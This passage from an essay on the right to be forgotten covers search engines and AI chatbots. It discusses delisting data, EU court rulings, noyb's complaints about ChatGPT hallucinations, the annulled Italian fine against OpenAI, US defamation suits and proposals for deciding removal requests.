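Google has made similar decisions about search results since 2014, the longest record of any private company. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019), by Bertram and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google, analysed requests to delist 3.2 million web addresses. Google agreed to a little under half of them. More than four in five requesters were private individuals, while politicians and other officials made up a few per cent.

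Officials are therefore not the main users of the right, although 3% of 3.2 million addresses would still be 96,000. Heavy users are a bigger concern, because people who can pay for help evidently use the right far more than others do. A group of 1,000 requesters, many of them law firms and reputation management services, generated 16% of the requests.

People outside Google can't examine most of the cases, so they can't tell from its approval rate whether it decided correctly. Complaints to data protection authorities are a little more informative. The EDPB noted in its guidelines on search engines that the share of addresses Google refused to delist had not risen in the five years after *Google Spain*, but the authorities were receiving more complaints about refusals. It thought people had become more aware that they could complain.

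A Milan court has ordered Google to change how it handles removal requests. Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) reports that the court ruled for members of an association called Algopolio in October and set a deadline of 15 November for the changes. Google must let people submit documents and must explain any refusal in terms they can understand, according to Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google di modificare* (2026). Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reports that the court considered Google's replies too standardised and automated to comply with Articles 17 and 21 of the GDPR.

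Google said that dedicated teams examine each case meticulously and that it would appeal. The same two articles apply to a chatbot company that relies on legitimate interest, so if the ruling stands, a form letter to Reed would probably be inadequate too.

### Who has to prove that a claim is false?

Two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to delist articles that criticised their investment model, saying the articles contained false claims. Google answered that it couldn't tell whether the claims were true. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the CJEU ruled on how much each side has to do to establish whether such claims are true.

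The person must show that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They only have to provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and they don't have to win a case against the publisher first. Google doesn't have to look for evidence itself or hold a hearing. If the person's evidence is good enough, Google must delist the page. If the inaccuracy isn't obvious, Google may refuse until a court or authority has decided. When Google learns of ongoing proceedings about the accuracy of a page, it must add a warning to the search result.

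OpenAI's policy on disputed facts is close to this rule, which is sensible when ChatGPT repeats a newspaper article. Reed can sue the newspaper and, if he wins, send OpenAI the judgment. The rule works much less well for a claim that the model invented. If ChatGPT invents a conviction for the nurse, she has no publisher to sue and no article to compare with the facts. She may be able to get a certificate that she has no criminal record, but not one that disproves an invented affair or patient complaint.

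A fairer rule would require the company to identify a source for any damaging claim about a named person once that person disputes it, and to block the claim if it can't find one. This is fairly easy when a chatbot has searched the web. Claims from the model's parameters would be harder to trace, but the company could still search the web for support before putting the burden of proof on the person.

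MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that a German court found Google legally liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Google was challenging the ruling in June. If the ruling is upheld, Google will find it harder to argue that it merely points to what others have published.

### The wrong birthday and the invented murders

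The privacy group noyb has brought two complaints that test these procedures for very different people. In 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI reportedly answered that it could not block the date without also blocking other information about the person.

Nobody needed to investigate the date of birth in this case, because the identity document that OpenAI asks for would show it. But the company lacked a tool precise enough to block only the wrong date. Such a tool might not have helped anyway, since a model that guesses birthdays may produce another wrong one. The better remedies are to have the chatbot look up the date in a reliable source or decline to give one for that person.

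The second complaint, from March 2025, concerned a private individual in Norway. According to BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, ChatGPT falsely told him that he had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The Decoder reports that the same answer correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children. The source of those details is unclear, but they made the false story worse because a neighbour who recognised them would have more reason to believe the rest.

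noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to train the model further so that it would stop producing inaccurate results. By then the visible problem had already gone. An AFP report in Dawn (2025) explains that ChatGPT had begun searching the web and no longer identified the man as a murderer, but that noyb believed the false information was still in the system.

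If the model made the story up, there may be nothing stored to delete. But noyb has good reason not to treat the case as closed, because a version without web search could make up something similar, and the man can't check every version.

The case has since moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its EU establishment, and the Irish authority was leading it by June 2025. On noyb's case page it is still listed as pending, and no published decision appears to have resolved either complaint. Someone who wants a false murder accusation removed quickly therefore has to rely on the company.

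### What became of the Italian fine

The only large penalty so far was a fine of €15 million that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed on OpenAI in November 2024. It had little to do with removal requests. As the Tribunale di Roma (2026) summarises them, the alleged violations were that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify the Garante of a data breach in March 2023
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis before training its models on personal data
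- given people too little information about how it used their data
- released ChatGPT without a system for checking users' ages
- not carried out a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI challenged the decision, and in March 2025 the Rome court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount.

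On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision without ruling on any of the alleged violations. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rules, the lead authority for a cross-border case is the one in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became such an establishment on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened its case but before it reached a decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and said it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland.

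The court disagreed and held that a case must move to the new lead authority as long as nobody has made a final decision. Otherwise, a court would have to examine whether each violation had ended, which is part of the merits, before deciding which authority could hear the case. Two authorities might also divide one company's conduct between them.

This makes it clear who is in charge, but it also lets a company launch a product across Europe, open an office in one country while regulators are investigating, and have the cases moved there. *Establish, Then Escape?* calls the court's reasoning on this point unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap around a launch. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) describes the outcome as a procedural defeat for the Garante that was in practice a defeat on the merits.

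Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the overturned fine as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. An appeal was still possible in March. Unless a higher court restores the fine, years of investigation will have produced no decision on whether OpenAI broke the law.

So the nurse can complain about ChatGPT to her own country's authority, but it will normally pass the complaint to Ireland. The Rome court lists exceptions for urgent cases and for those that substantially affect people in only one country. She can also sue. The lawyers in the Milan case stressed that the court had accepted jurisdiction over Google, so an Italian court may currently be able to act against a foreign company when the Italian regulator can't.

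### Defamation suits in the United States

An American who finds a false claim about themselves has no general right to have it erased, but can sue for defamation. The radio host Mark Walters brought what appears to have been the first such suit over a chatbot's output, and lost in Georgia in May 2025. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement.

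The court ruled for OpenAI for three separate reasons. First, it found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, and according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025), Walters hadn't shown that the journalist believed it. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports the second reason, that Walters hadn't shown even ordinary negligence, though as a public figure he had to meet the stricter standard of fault, and the third, that he hadn't shown he was harmed.

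As a private individual, the nurse would find it easier to prove fault, but she could still lose for the other two reasons. If a friend reads a false statement that she was convicted of a crime and doesn't believe it, she may have no claim. If an employer believes it, she may never find out why she didn't get the job.

Two newer suits against Google have progressed further. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July the company failed to get a case by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses what Calvert calls a "sensational" theory that Starbuck might prove Google's knowledge with output from its own chatbot that supposedly incriminated the company. Courts should be very cautious about this theory, because a model that invents facts about Starbuck can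 also invent facts about Google, which makes its output weak evidence of what anyone at the company knew.

The other case is more relevant to removal requests. Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026) describes an amended complaint that James Keene, an author and television producer, filed on 14 October, after a judge let part of his case proceed in September. Keene alleges, but has not yet proved, that AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence, and that false claims continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google they were wrong.

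If Keene can show that Google received clear evidence and did nothing, Google will find it harder to claim it didn't know. A removal request could then be useful even where the law gives no right to erasure, because it creates a dated record of what the company knew. That would give companies a reason to take such requests seriously in the United States. But this applies only to false information, and winning damages doesn't by itself correct the model.

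### Leaving private people out by default

These cases all start when someone discovers what a model generates about them. Most people never will, which is the best argument for protecting private individuals before anyone complains. The IAPP article proposes that developers anonymise private individuals in the training data and block their details in answers. Public figures would stay in the data but could ask for particular outputs to be blocked.

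Moerel is especially critical of opt-out lists, where people name the websites that developers shouldn't scrape for their data. France's CNIL and the EDPB have both suggested something similar. Many people wouldn't register, and the developer could then treat their silence as permission. A list also makes individuals do work that should be the developer's. The nurse has forgotten that the club page exists, so she wouldn't think to list it.

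Someone must first identify the public roles, and fame is a poor guide to them. An abusive employer doesn't become a public figure until somebody reports the abuse, and if the model has masked the name by default, the reports are harder to connect. Removing too much is also hard to notice, because nobody is told about a fact the model never learned.

The argument for exclusion is much stronger for some facts than for others. Moerel notes that a developer can find phone numbers and email addresses by their format and remove them without damaging the context a model needs to learn language. Deciding which names of private people to remove from news reports takes more judgement, and masking them all by default would do real damage.

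### Keeping facts until someone objects

Search engines, by contrast, include whatever they find and consider removal when someone asks. The CJEU accepted this approach for sensitive data in *GC and Others*. It keeps the record as complete as possible and lets the people affected say which facts hurt them. A man may not mind if a model's answers mention his old bankruptcy but care a great deal if they include his address, and no general rule could predict that.

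The system also relies on people who don't know they need to act. The nurse has to discover the leak, document it and explain it to each company. Judging by Google's figures, people with lawyers will probably use the system disproportionately, although most requesters are private individuals.

Officials can use removal requests as well. Suppose a councillor who plans to stand for parliament asks a chatbot company to remove a dozen unflattering facts about votes and expenses, one at a time. Each fact may look minor to a reviewer in another country, but removing them all could change what voters learn about the councillor. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Il diritto all'oblio non è un colpo di spugna* makes this objection about newspaper archives, arguing that if publishers had to delete whatever someone now finds inconvenient, the people involved in events could reshape the record for their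 own benefit.

The nine factors should stop the crudest attempts, because OpenAI considers whether information helps people evaluate someone's public conduct. But the councillor writes the request and supplies the evidence, and nobody presents the opposing case. A company could reduce the risk by checking whether a requester holds or is seeking office and reviewing all requests about the same official together.

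### Should companies decide at all?

A data protection authority or a court has advantages over a company in deciding removal requests. It can hear both sides, demand documents, give reasons that others can rely on, and settle the disputed facts that OpenAI says it can't investigate. It also has no commercial interest in the outcome.

A company's interests could favor either granting or refusing a request. Blocking a name is a cheap way to end a dispute with someone who threatens to sue, and the users who lose information can't make a similar threat. But if a request requires expensive changes to the model, the company has a reason to refuse. Higa, Bedikian and Costa (2025), in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*, argue that the GDPR's exceptions for free expression, research and the public interest give AI companies legal grounds to deny requests outright, even if someone invents an effective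 way to erase data. They overstate this somewhat, because a company can't refuse a request just by naming an exception. No plausible public interest covers the nurse's number, for example. In Reed's case, though, the exceptions could justify almost any decision, which is a good reason for someone other than the company to decide.

The main problem is volume. In the first five years of removal requests, people asked Google to remove 3.2 million addresses, or about 1,750 a day. If a judge spent half a day on each, nearly 900 judges would have to work every day on one company's search results. Few requests need half a day, but even simple ones would overwhelm an authority that has left a false murder accusation pending for well over a year. The nurse would keep getting calls from strangers while she waited for a hearing.

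### Published criteria and an appeal

Under the remaining proposal, the company decides first under public rules, and an independent body can reconsider the result. This is the most practical of the four, because easy requests can be settled within days and regulators can concentrate on cases like Reed's. Published decisions on hard cases would also help show how much each factor counts. OpenAI already has part of this system, with its nine factors and the right to complain to an authority. The Milan order would strengthen it by requiring reasons that a person can challenge.

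The bodies that hear appeals are often slow, which makes an appeal less useful. Companies could pay for a faster independent panel, but people would reasonably question its independence. A deadline would help more. If the company or regulator hadn't decided on a request within a month, the chatbot could stop giving out a private individual's contact details until there was a decision, and the public would lose almost nothing. The same temporary rule would be dangerous for information about an official, who could time a request to keep the information hidden during an election campaign.

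Appeals also come almost entirely from people whose requests were refused. The nurse knows if a company refuses her request and can complain, but if it wrongly agrees to remove information about Reed's fraud against the council, voters aren't told and so can't appeal. When a search engine delists a page, readers can still find it under another search term, and the publisher may discover what happened. When a fact is missing from a chatbot's answers, readers and publishers have no similar way to tell that it was removed.

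Outside reviewers could check a random sample of accepted requests as well as refused ones, without publishing the names. Companies could also report how many requests they accept from officials, other public figures and private people, as Google does for its search results. Those figures wouldn't show whether a particular decision was right, but if removals for politicians rose suddenly before an election, the reviewers would know to check them.
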